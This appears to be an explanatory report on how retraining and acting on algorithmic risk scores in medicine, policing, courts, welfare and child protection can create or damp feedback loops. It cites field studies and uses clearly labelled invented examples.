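Retraining can change who gets flagged even when the model has had no effect on its data. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. They split the records into six batches by date and compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on a random sample of all past data, and retraining on all past data.

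The two strategies that drew on all past data had an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.65. Retraining on the latest batch gave 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as never retraining. Bilionis and colleagues also report that retraining on the latest batch increased the differences between groups of patients, although their averages are less consistent. Compared with retraining on all past data, it widened the gaps between age, income and education groups in how many high-risk weeks the model caught, but narrowed the gap between boys and girls.

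From one version to the next, 0% to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk. Unstable predictions were more common for girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated households. For example, they affected 5.4% of lower-income patients and 3.6% of higher-income patients. The predictions couldn't have influenced any of these patients' care, so a changed score after retraining is not in itself a sign of feedback.

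### How a harmful model can look more accurate

Even a model that nobody retrains can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

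The following invented numbers are for 100 patients with each type of tumour. The centre treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is at least 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among all 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

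The model causes 20 more deaths, and its AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But retraining would remove this warning. The new model would predict 20%, match the records and keep the higher AUC, while the same patients still went untreated.

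A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the actual rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to decide on treatment, then either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the change made no difference to the outcomes. A hospital that requires models to stay calibrated would therefore reject every model that helps patients.

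A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose two groups of 100 people have heart-attack risks of 10% and 30%, and nobody receives preventive treatment. A model identifies the second group, and treatment halves their risk to 15%. There are 15 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the groups' risks are now closer together. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of systems in use, found that most studies didn't report accuracy after deployment. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether those two models were failing or helping to prevent the illness they predicted.

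The proofs about AUC assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Under those assumptions, a hospital can tell from the change in AUC whether the model did harm, if it also knows which of the two policies it had before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In numerical experiments that did not assume unusually strong treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

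## What do police, court and welfare systems in use show?

Police forces, courts and welfare agencies supply most of the real cases cited as proof that using risk scores raises them. Journalists and auditors have often established whom a system hurt, and sometimes whether it held a harmful association, but hardly anyone has measured whether its own use raised its scores. The closest attempt, a study of police patrols in an American city, measured how acting on the scores changed the crime records, but did not track the scores themselves.

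### Arrests in the Los Angeles trials

The Los Angeles trials of PredPol's algorithm also produced evidence about whom officers arrested. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests in the three police divisions that took part between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the algorithm's map of 20 target squares or a crime analyst's. Officers didn't know which they had, so any consistent difference in arrests between the two kinds of day must come from the maps.

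Among the Black, Latino and White people arrested, Black and Latino people made up 86.6% on algorithm days and 86.2% on analyst days. If the maps made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time. Police made 326 arrests inside the target squares on algorithm days, nearly twice the 169 on analyst days. But the algorithm's squares had more crime, and arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

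There were too few arrests inside the squares to rule out a sizeable effect. Most of them took place in the Southwest division, where the Black share was 70% on analyst days (71 of 102) and 76% on algorithm days (158 of 208). Chance could easily explain the gap, but the figures are also compatible with a rise of up to 17 percentage points, by the usual margin of error. Brantingham and colleagues add that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. They also couldn't tell whether arrests were already biased on both kinds of day.

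The trials were also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Officers in the same divisions used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analysts' maps on others, and crimes from all those days went into the same records. If patrols had gradually distorted those records, they would have distorted both sets of maps. A better test would compare divisions that had used the algorithm for years with divisions that had never used it. The longest trial lasted 239 days. Semsar and colleagues point out that the arrest study didn't examine where patrols were concentrated after long use.

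A self-reinforcing loop was unlikely in any case, because the program used only burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a program uses arrests or offences that officers can choose to ignore. Two of these three researchers also co-wrote the original trial study. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

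### What patrols do to the records behind the next forecast

Jabri came closer to measuring the loop in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), a study of an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In each shift, PredPol gave officers the 24 highest-scoring squares in every district to patrol between calls. On 20 November 2019, the police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes the program used, which changed the list of squares. The program kept calculating the old list, but officers no longer saw it.

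This gave Jabri a comparison group. Squares on the old list had similar forecasts before and after the change, but after it the police no longer used that list to decide where to send officers. The analysis accounts for squares that appeared on both lists. The table gives the results per 1,000 squares per day shift.

| Recorded events | Average in listed squares | Estimated effect of listing | Did the program learn from them? |
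|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | Yes, most types |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | No |

The direction of the feedback therefore depended on the type of crime. Patrols prevented serious crimes, which would lower a square's later scores. They also led to more calls about shots fired, which would raise later scores. Residents may be more likely to call when police are nearby, or officers may have heard the shots themselves. The first effect was larger, so on balance the loop seems to have been self-cancelling. On these estimates, a square listed for every day shift would record about one fewer serious crime a year and one extra call about shots fired every five years.

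The estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for serious crime runs from almost no effect to 5.8 fewer crimes per 1,000 squares. The jurisdiction didn't record where its patrol cars went, so Jabri knew which squares officers were told to visit but not whether they went. The evidence for an increase in traffic incidents is weak. If the increase is real, it fits O'Neil's argument about minor offences, because although this program did not reinforce itself, one that learned from traffic stops could have done so in the same streets.

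During the patrols, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell in listed squares and the squares around them, but arrests of Black people for those crimes did not. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. Black residents therefore bore more of the burden of the patrols, even though the feedback loop as a whole probably didn't raise scores.

The list also changed a good deal. During the roughly nine months Jabri studied, 1,924 squares appeared on the old list at least once. Nearly half of them were on it for fewer than six day shifts, and about 6% for more than 100. The list would probably have changed less if all the patrols had ended up going to a few places, although that 6% may have accounted for a large share of patrols.

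### Forecasts based on what victims report

Many police forces now keep arrests out of the data their models use. For example, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a trial in Pittsburgh whose model used only certain reported offences and emergency calls. This removes the most obvious feedback loop, but the model can still learn a false association if residents of some areas are less willing to call the police.

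In their Bogotá simulation, Akpinar and colleagues (2021) showed this effect with artificial crimes. They deleted some of these crimes according to how often victims in each district went to the police. Semsar and colleagues note that the simulation included no patrols, so it shows how a harmful association arises but not whether it grows. The people harmed in this case are victims whose districts get too little protection.

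Evidence from real forecasts is harder to get. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol predictions for dozens of American cities between 2018 and 2021, after Gizmodo found more than seven million predictions exposed online. The forecasts fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. The analysis compared places rather than successive versions of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the pattern came from feedback, differences in reporting or real differences in crime.

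A later analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime, according to the R Street Institute. A strong self-reinforcing loop should have produced many matches, because officers sent to a square would have recorded crimes there. Either no such loop existed in Plainfield or officers rarely acted on the predictions.

### Lists of people in Chicago and Florida

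Some police forces have scored people instead of places. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, launched in 2012, gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for how likely they were to be involved in violence, as either attacker or victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to interest the police, according to the R Street Institute.

*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police list of people judged to be at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The study, done for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that police were using the list to find suspects after shootings.

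Those arrests could have created a feedback loop, because later versions of the score took earlier arrests into account. Someone arrested because of the list could then score higher, even without a conviction. Chicago's inspector general criticised the program for unreliable scores and for attaching consequences to arrests that had not led to convictions, and the city shut it down in 2019. RAND measured the link between the list and arrests but not how much those arrests raised anyone's later score.

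Acting on the score may also have made one prediction come true. Police visited Robert McDaniel, who had only a minor record, to warn him that he was on the list. McDaniel told The Verge in 2021 that people in the neighbourhood took the visits as a sign that he was an informer, and that he was later shot because of it. If he is right, acting on the score helped cause the violence it predicted, so the score was both accurate and harmful in this one case.

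From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. Deputies made more than 12,500 visits, and at least one in ten of the people on the list were minors, according to newspaper reporting cited by The Markup. Former deputies said they were ordered to pressure people until they moved away or sued. To settle a lawsuit in 2024, the office paid four residents $105,000, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights and ended the program permanently, according to the R Street Institute. The harm is well documented, but neither account covers whether the visits raised people's later scores.

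### What police use in 2026

Most of the systems that started this debate are no longer in use. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. The R Street Institute reported in July 2026 that standalone predictive policing had largely declined in the United States, while prediction had become part of larger products. SoundThinking, for example, took over the customers of PredPol's successor and includes forecasts in a wider set of tools. In the European Union, a ban on predicting crime by profiling individuals took effect in February 2025.

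Newer products are often harder to classify. Firstenberg (2026) reports in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* that police around San Francisco are buying software from Peregrine, and that critics fear the software will lead to more racial profiling. Software that searches and combines police data can influence whom officers stop without giving anyone a risk score, so the theory of retraining may not apply to it.

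The Associated Press report *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed that US Border Patrol cameras record number plates across the country and that an algorithm flags vehicles whose routes look suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to find a reason to pull the driver over. Police in Texas stopped a delivery driver named Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo in this way. They found no contraband but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

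404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (September 2026) named the units that carry out a related practice. These Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams examine people's financial activity and other data, then pass tips to local police about drivers who are not suspected of any particular crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* notes that two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors are known to have such teams and that the agency wouldn't say whether others do.

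According to the reports, an algorithm flags routes, and agents study financial records. News coverage sometimes describes these programs as scoring drivers, but the reports don't establish that drivers receive a numerical score or that any model learns from the results of stops. Tau and Burke couldn't find out how the algorithm defines an odd route.

If a model did learn from these stops, its labels would be selective, because police find contraband only in cars they search. Claims about accuracy conflict. One former agent said that searches found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. A deputy who had searched a businessman's car and found nothing said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Only comparing flagged cars with cars stopped at random could show whether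 the flags are informative.

The choice of label would matter too. *Predictive policing stories*, by Cushing and Masnick, describes a Border Patrol tip about a man driving across Montana whose finances supposedly suggested drug dealing. Local police charged him with drunk driving instead. If Border Patrol counted every arrest as a success, this stop would seem to confirm a link between unusual finances and crime, even though some drivers stopped at random would also be drunk.

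### How one person's score can ratchet up in court

Courts in many American states use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial and how strictly to supervise people on parole. A high score can lead to detention or closer supervision, and people may then lose their jobs or be caught in minor breaches of the rules. The same person may be assessed many times, and the next assessment may count the lost job or the breach as a sign of risk.

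*Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat Use Risk Assessments* represents this with a simple rule. Let pᵢ be a person's chance of being rated high-risk at assessment number i, and let Xᵢ₋₁ be 1 if the previous rating was high and 0 if it was low. Then

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1).

Everyone starts with a one-half chance of a high rating. After a high rating at the first assessment, the chance at the second is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3, or two thirds. A second high rating raises it to three quarters, while a low one returns it to one half. Each new rating counts for less than the one before, so early assessments have the greatest influence on a person's later ratings.

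This is the urn from the policing model. It starts with one ball of each colour, and each draw adds one ball. Adding more or less than one ball represents decisions that have more or less effect on a person's life. The table shows what happens to people who are identical at the start.

| Balls added per decision | Chance of a second high rating after a first | Where people end up in the long run |
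|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | About 95% have a chance between 29% and 71% |
| 1 | 67% | Every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely |
| 10 | 92% | About 81% have a chance below 10% or above 90% |

As in the policing version, the average score and any initial gap between two groups stay the same. The model therefore shows how luck can raise one person's score and lower an identical person's, but not why scores would rise overall. The gap would grow if one group faced a bias at every assessment. With one ball per decision, an extra two percentage points each time would produce a gap of about three points after ten assessments and seven after 100.

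Real scores can rise overall because a criminal record is easier to acquire than to lose. Suppose every parolee breaks a minor rule, such as a curfew, once a year. Each breach an officer records permanently adds one point to the parolee's score, and anyone with three points is put under strict supervision. Officers notice half the breaches under strict supervision but only a tenth under ordinary supervision.

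After ten years, parolees who started with three points will have an average of eight, while those who started with two will have an average of 4.4. The gap will have grown from one point to 3.6, although everyone behaved the same way. About a third of those who started with two points will still have two, because no officer ever noticed a breach. Letting old points expire would weaken this effect. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, partly does this by giving special weight to court dates missed in the past two years.

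There is good field evidence for one step in the process, that detention before trial makes conviction more likely. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants whose cases had gone, more or less at random, to stricter or more lenient judges. Detention led to more convictions mainly because more of the detained defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced employment, but had no net effect on later crime. Since the Public Safety Assessment counts earlier convictions, detention can raise a person's next score without making that person any more likely to offend.

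This evidence on judges' decisions doesn't show how often a risk score changes them or how much later scores rise. The urn model doesn't show this either, because its results are theoretical. The paper that presents the model also mentions a finding that longer sentences in Philadelphia led to more imprisonment later, but gives no figures.

Evidence of a harmful association is stronger. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimated how many offences by different groups never lead to an arrest and added them to real arrest records. Four risk tools then in use gave Black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than those of White people with similar arrest records. The gap was 4.5 to 11 points between Black and White people with similar estimated offending. This larger gap depends on the estimates of hidden crime, but we would expect the gap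 to widen this way if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known welfare case is the Dutch one that Baumann cites. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for childcare benefit. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but weren't told why the model had selected them. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the model as self-learning and says the tax office developed it from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

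The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. The tax office had no need to know whether an applicant was Dutch, because foreign parents living legally in the country could also qualify. Neither investigation checked a random sample of applications, so neither shows whether foreign applicants made more mistakes, for instance because the forms were in their second language. Even if they did, treating nationality as a warning sign exposed honest applicants to more checks because of what others had done.

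If the office updated the model with the mistakes that staff found, as the description "self-learning" suggests, the system could have produced the same self-reinforcing loop as in the invented welfare agency. But neither Amnesty nor the authority measured whether foreign applicants' scores rose over successive versions, so there is no such evidence for the claim, often made about this case, that the algorithm was a runaway one.

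Most of the financial ruin came from what officials did after selecting a family. The tax office interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove payment of a €200 contribution might have to repay all of it. Officials also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until 2019.

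Officials also accused people without using the model. Special fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to hundreds of their customers at once, because they assumed most were cheating. A separate blacklist held suspicions, many of them unproven, about some 270,000 people. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents. In its report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. A model that didn't use nationality would have distributed the checks more fairly, but a small paperwork mistake could still have ruined a family financially.

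### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam let outsiders examine its model much more closely. The city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare for possible investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the model and its training data and published its findings with WIRED in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. It used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' subjective notes on things like appearance. When the journalists changed one characteristic at a time, they found that being a woman, being a parent or having trouble with Dutch each raised the score. Their test doesn't show whether the links the model had learned were false. To find out, the city would have needed to investigate a random sample of everyone on welfare.

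Past investigations are a poor substitute for a random sample. Suppose 10% of single mothers and 10% of single men break a rule, but officials investigate mothers only after a specific tip and men at random. If 30% of the tips are correct, the files will show a violation rate of 30% for mothers and 10% for men. A model trained on these files would send more investigators to single mothers, even though both groups break the rule equally often.

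Rotterdam stopped using the model after the city's audit office warned in 2021 that it could produce biased results. The journalists tested only one version, so they couldn't tell whether retraining had increased the differences. The people most affected were those the city investigated without cause, since investigators can question people closely about their money, relationships and living arrangements.

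### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications for closer review before the city paid anything. It used only 15 characteristics, and the developers left out nationality, gender and postcode. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, and it tested for bias before using the model on real applications.

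The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though it had no direct information about nationality. Its training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. In response, the developers reweighted those cases, counting files from some groups more and others less. In tests on past data, this largely removed the difference.

The city then ran a pilot on new applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. One likely reason is that the developers had corrected the model using data on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, who differed from the new applicants in the pilot.

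Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023, before any version of the model had been trained on the investigations it prompted, so feedback can't explain the reversal. An agency that had used such a model for years might easily have mistaken the same change for a feedback loop.

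## Do the people who act on scores correct the drift or feed it?

In most systems that courts, police and welfare agencies use, a staff member sees the score and decides how to act on it. That decision often becomes a training label for the next model. A reviewer who overrules a wrong score therefore keeps the error out of the training data, but one who defers to it adds an error that the next model learns from as if someone had confirmed it.

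### From wrong flags to false labels

Suppose a welfare agency's model wrongly flags 100 honest claimants, and staff review each flag and decide whether to record fraud. Accepting 20% of the wrong flags would add 20 false labels to the training data, while accepting 80% would add 80.

Suppose that over many rounds the agency trains each model on only the newest records. Each false label leads the next model to flag one more honest claimant, on top of the 100 it would have flagged anyway.

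| Wrong flags that staff accept | False labels in the first round | Wrong flags in the second round | Wrong flags in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 120 | 125 |
| 55% | 55 | 155 | 222 |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 500 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | Keep rising |

This is the same recursion as Hardt's, with the acceptance rate as the feedback strength. The results depend on the one-for-one link between false labels and new flags, which is invented. If each false label produced only half a new flag on average, the number would level off at 200 even if staff accepted everything.

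The calculation applies where the reviewer's verdict is the label, as when an official decides that a mistake on a form was fraud, but not where the reviewer only agrees to look into a case. If an inspector asks for bank statements and they show that the claimant was honest, the record will be correct, although the claimant still had to go through the check.

It also matters whether reviewers can tell wrong flags from right ones. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported at a conference that participants followed the AI's advice 55% of the time, regardless of its bias. Suppose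 reviewers treated fraud flags the same way, and 100 of 200 flags were wrong. They would accept 55 of the right flags and 55 of the wrong ones. This would produce fewer false labels than accepting every flag, but half the fraud labels would still be false.

### When people make a good model worse

Reviewers can also overrule scores that were right. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a firm that trains each new model on decisions people made with the help of the last one. Later versions get better until they level off if people improve on the model's answers, but decline if people make them worse. The firm can't tell which is happening if it judges each model by how well it matches those same decisions.

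The same reviewers can improve an inaccurate model and make an accurate one worse. Suppose they correct 20% of a model's wrong answers and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and each new model reproduces their decisions exactly. If the first model is right 60% of the time, the reviewers' decisions are right 65% of the time, and later models climb towards 80%. If the first model is right 95% of the time, their decisions are right about 91% of the time, and later models fall towards 80%.

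Sühr and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,408 people. Each solved ten puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and each puzzle came with a model's suggestion. People improved on suggestions of widely varying quality, but some handed in a worse answer than the model's, even though comparing the two totals was easy. Paying people for better answers didn't help. The researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. Caseworkers have no such total to compare, so that figure probably has little relevance to risk scores.

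### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether staff notice wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that the child would be removed from home or reported again. The fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to workers with the scores the model would have produced from the right inputs, for 11,802 reports.

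Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool marked some cases as "mandatory" and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake.

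This difference makes review less reliable as a way to stop a self-reinforcing loop, because such a loop produces scores that are too high. However, a social worker visits the family before the county decides whether to open a case, so the county has a second chance to notice a false alarm before it becomes a label.

The workers could also look up the correct facts in the county's records, an advantage they would lack against a drifting score. When a feedback loop inflates a score, every input may be accurate. The earlier investigations listed in the file, for example, really took place. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured errors against the model's corrected score, not against what was happening to the child. Their study is therefore good evidence that people catch faulty data, but weak evidence that they catch a harmful association.

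De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that having learned to decide cases before the tool arrived helped the workers. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without them. Correction could therefore weaken as these senior colleagues leave. But they were far more likely to order an investigation at the same score, so a team that departs from the scores won't necessarily produce fewer false alarms.

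### Caseworkers who seldom changed their minds

Most studies use staff's decisions to infer what they made of a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment for about 12 minutes each. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. It told those teams to discuss each report before looking up the score.

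The caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". They paid attention to very high and very low scores, but when a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away, arguing for example that it gave too much weight to a family's history or didn't reflect what had just happened in the home. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions. Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score, a 16 in one case and a 20 in the other. Both teams had planned not to investigate and then decided to do more.

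If all reviewers behaved like this, few errors in the scores would reach the training data. But the sample is so small that, within the usual margin of error, a ten-point higher score could still raise the odds of an investigation by as much as 80%. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, so any error they shared with the model would have gone unchallenged.

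A randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), had a more encouraging result. It covered 4,681 children whose families had been reported to a child protection agency. For a random selection of families, teams could consult a similar score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. Teams with access to the score did not carry out more investigations overall, nor did they investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score summed up the family's history and left more time to discuss what had changed.

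In that agency, acting on the score did not add extra high-scoring children to the next round of data, so there was little to drive a self-reinforcing loop. The score was based only on past records, but the staff also had the new allegation and were free to ignore the score.

Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, came to the opposite view about a large county in the western United States, where they found that following the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. But removals are the agency's own decisions, and the model had learned from such decisions. Grimon and Mills measured harm to children from hospital records, which the agency doesn't control, so their comparison is the more convincing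 one. (Vaithianathan also helped to develop several of these tools.)

### Why the top of the scale matters

Two other results show that high scores can change what staff do. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, staff could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Seeing the scores had small effects that faded over time, mainly fewer investigations of low-risk children. But cases just above the line between "high" and "very high", where the screen colour changed from orange to red, were more likely to be investigated than almost identical cases just below it. There was no such increase at the other three colour changes.

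The second result comes from a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that when supervisors saw a score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and were more often placed in foster care. Little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment were also less frequent, which suggests that the extra attention protected some children. The study found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

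Many of these tools are trained on foster-care placements. If such a tool leads to more placements among children with high scores, the data used to retrain it will include more placements among similar children, whether or not each was necessary, and its scores could rise. A tool trained on later reports of maltreatment would have fewer of them in its data, and its scores could fall. Allegheny's tool has a model for each outcome, so acting on its scores could raise the scores from one model and lower those from the other.

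Staff who act only on extreme scores can hold back a feedback loop until rising scores reach their threshold. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, each have 5% of their cases at every score from 1 to 20, and staff investigate only scores of 18 or more. They investigate 15% of each group. If feedback then adds two points to every score in group B, a case that rises from 10 to 12 is still not investigated, but the cases that had 16 and 17 now are, so staff investigate 25% of that group.

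Allegheny's tool ranks cases and divides them into 20 bands of equal size. If the county redrew the bands after the same two-point rise, 15% of all cases would still score 18 or more, but those cases would include 20% of group B and only 10% of group A. The total number of investigations would not change, so a manager who tracked only the total would miss the shift between groups.

### Doctors who defer

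Several experiments have found that less experienced doctors defer most to AI. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Some of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step 77% of the time when the estimate was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Advanced trainees stayed at around 90% in both situations.

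Experience may protect less than this suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. People could come to trust a model in the same way if it works well for years before it starts to drift.

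Only some of these mistakes would become false labels. If a doctor believes a score that is too high and orders a biopsy, the laboratory will report healthy tissue, so the record is correct even though the patient had an unnecessary procedure. If the doctor believes a score that is too low, nobody takes a sample, and the breast may be recorded as healthy until the cancer is found. In the study of trainees, wrong estimates reduced the early-stage group's accuracy from 76% to 48% for harmless cases and from 92% to 48% for cancers. If the labels come from biopsies, the missed cancers would do more damage to the next model than the unnecessary biopsies.

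### Reviewers who pick up the model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that a reviewer's own judgement can shift, as well as the decision to defer discussed so far. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

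New participants then answered each set themselves, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. They switched in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% for other participants who saw human answers instead. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's also shifted toward "sad", from 49.9% before they began working with the AI to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who worked with human answers showed no such shift.

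The AI had exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it classified every set as sad. The example of the nurses and doctors shows the same effect. Models may therefore be especially likely to exaggerate bias in labels based on hurried or inconsistent human decisions.

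These results weaken the case for a common safeguard, used by the teams in Douglas County, which is to have reviewers judge a case before they see its score. The participants also judged first, and their judgement still drifted. In another task, which involved moving dots, a biased algorithm influenced people as much as an accurate one did, but they thought it had influenced them less. The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, so learning from an AI is not harmful in itself.

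Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second AI on the shifted answers, so their experiments covered only part of the loop. It isn't known how long the shift lasts. Judging hundreds of sets of faces in quick succession is also very different from discussing a family with colleagues for 12 minutes.

### When nobody reviews

If a system acts on its scores automatically, the acceptance rate is 100%, as it was for false alarms in the harshest of the simulated hospitals. In the invented welfare agency, this was the only rate in the table at which wrong flags kept rising. Automatic action also ignores information that staff have and the model lacks. For example, the child protection tools studied by Eiermann and colleagues and by Grimon and Mills don't use the new allegation. A system that acted on those scores alone would base its decisions about families entirely on their past records, including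 records of the agency's own earlier decisions.

A rule can have some of the same effect even when people still make the decision. Allegheny's "mandatory" mark made it harder to reject a high score, although workers still declined to investigate a third of the marked cases. Grimon and Mills estimated the effect of requiring an investigation above a certain score at the agency they studied, and concluded that leaving the choice to staff was probably better.

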